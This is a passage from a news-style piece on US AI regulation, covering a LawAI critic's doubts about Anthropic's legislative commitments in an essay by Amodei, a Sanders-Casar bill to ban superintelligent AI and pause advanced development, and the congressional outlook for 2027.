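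Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill it has supported, an industry draft from October, would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block dangerous models. In his essay, Amodei opposes broad limits on state laws and promises to make the legislation one of his top priorities. Readers will be able to judge that promise better by whether Anthropic supports a strong bill in Congress than by another essay.

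A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would go much further, permanently banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which could improve the chances of some AI law, but Trump can still veto one.
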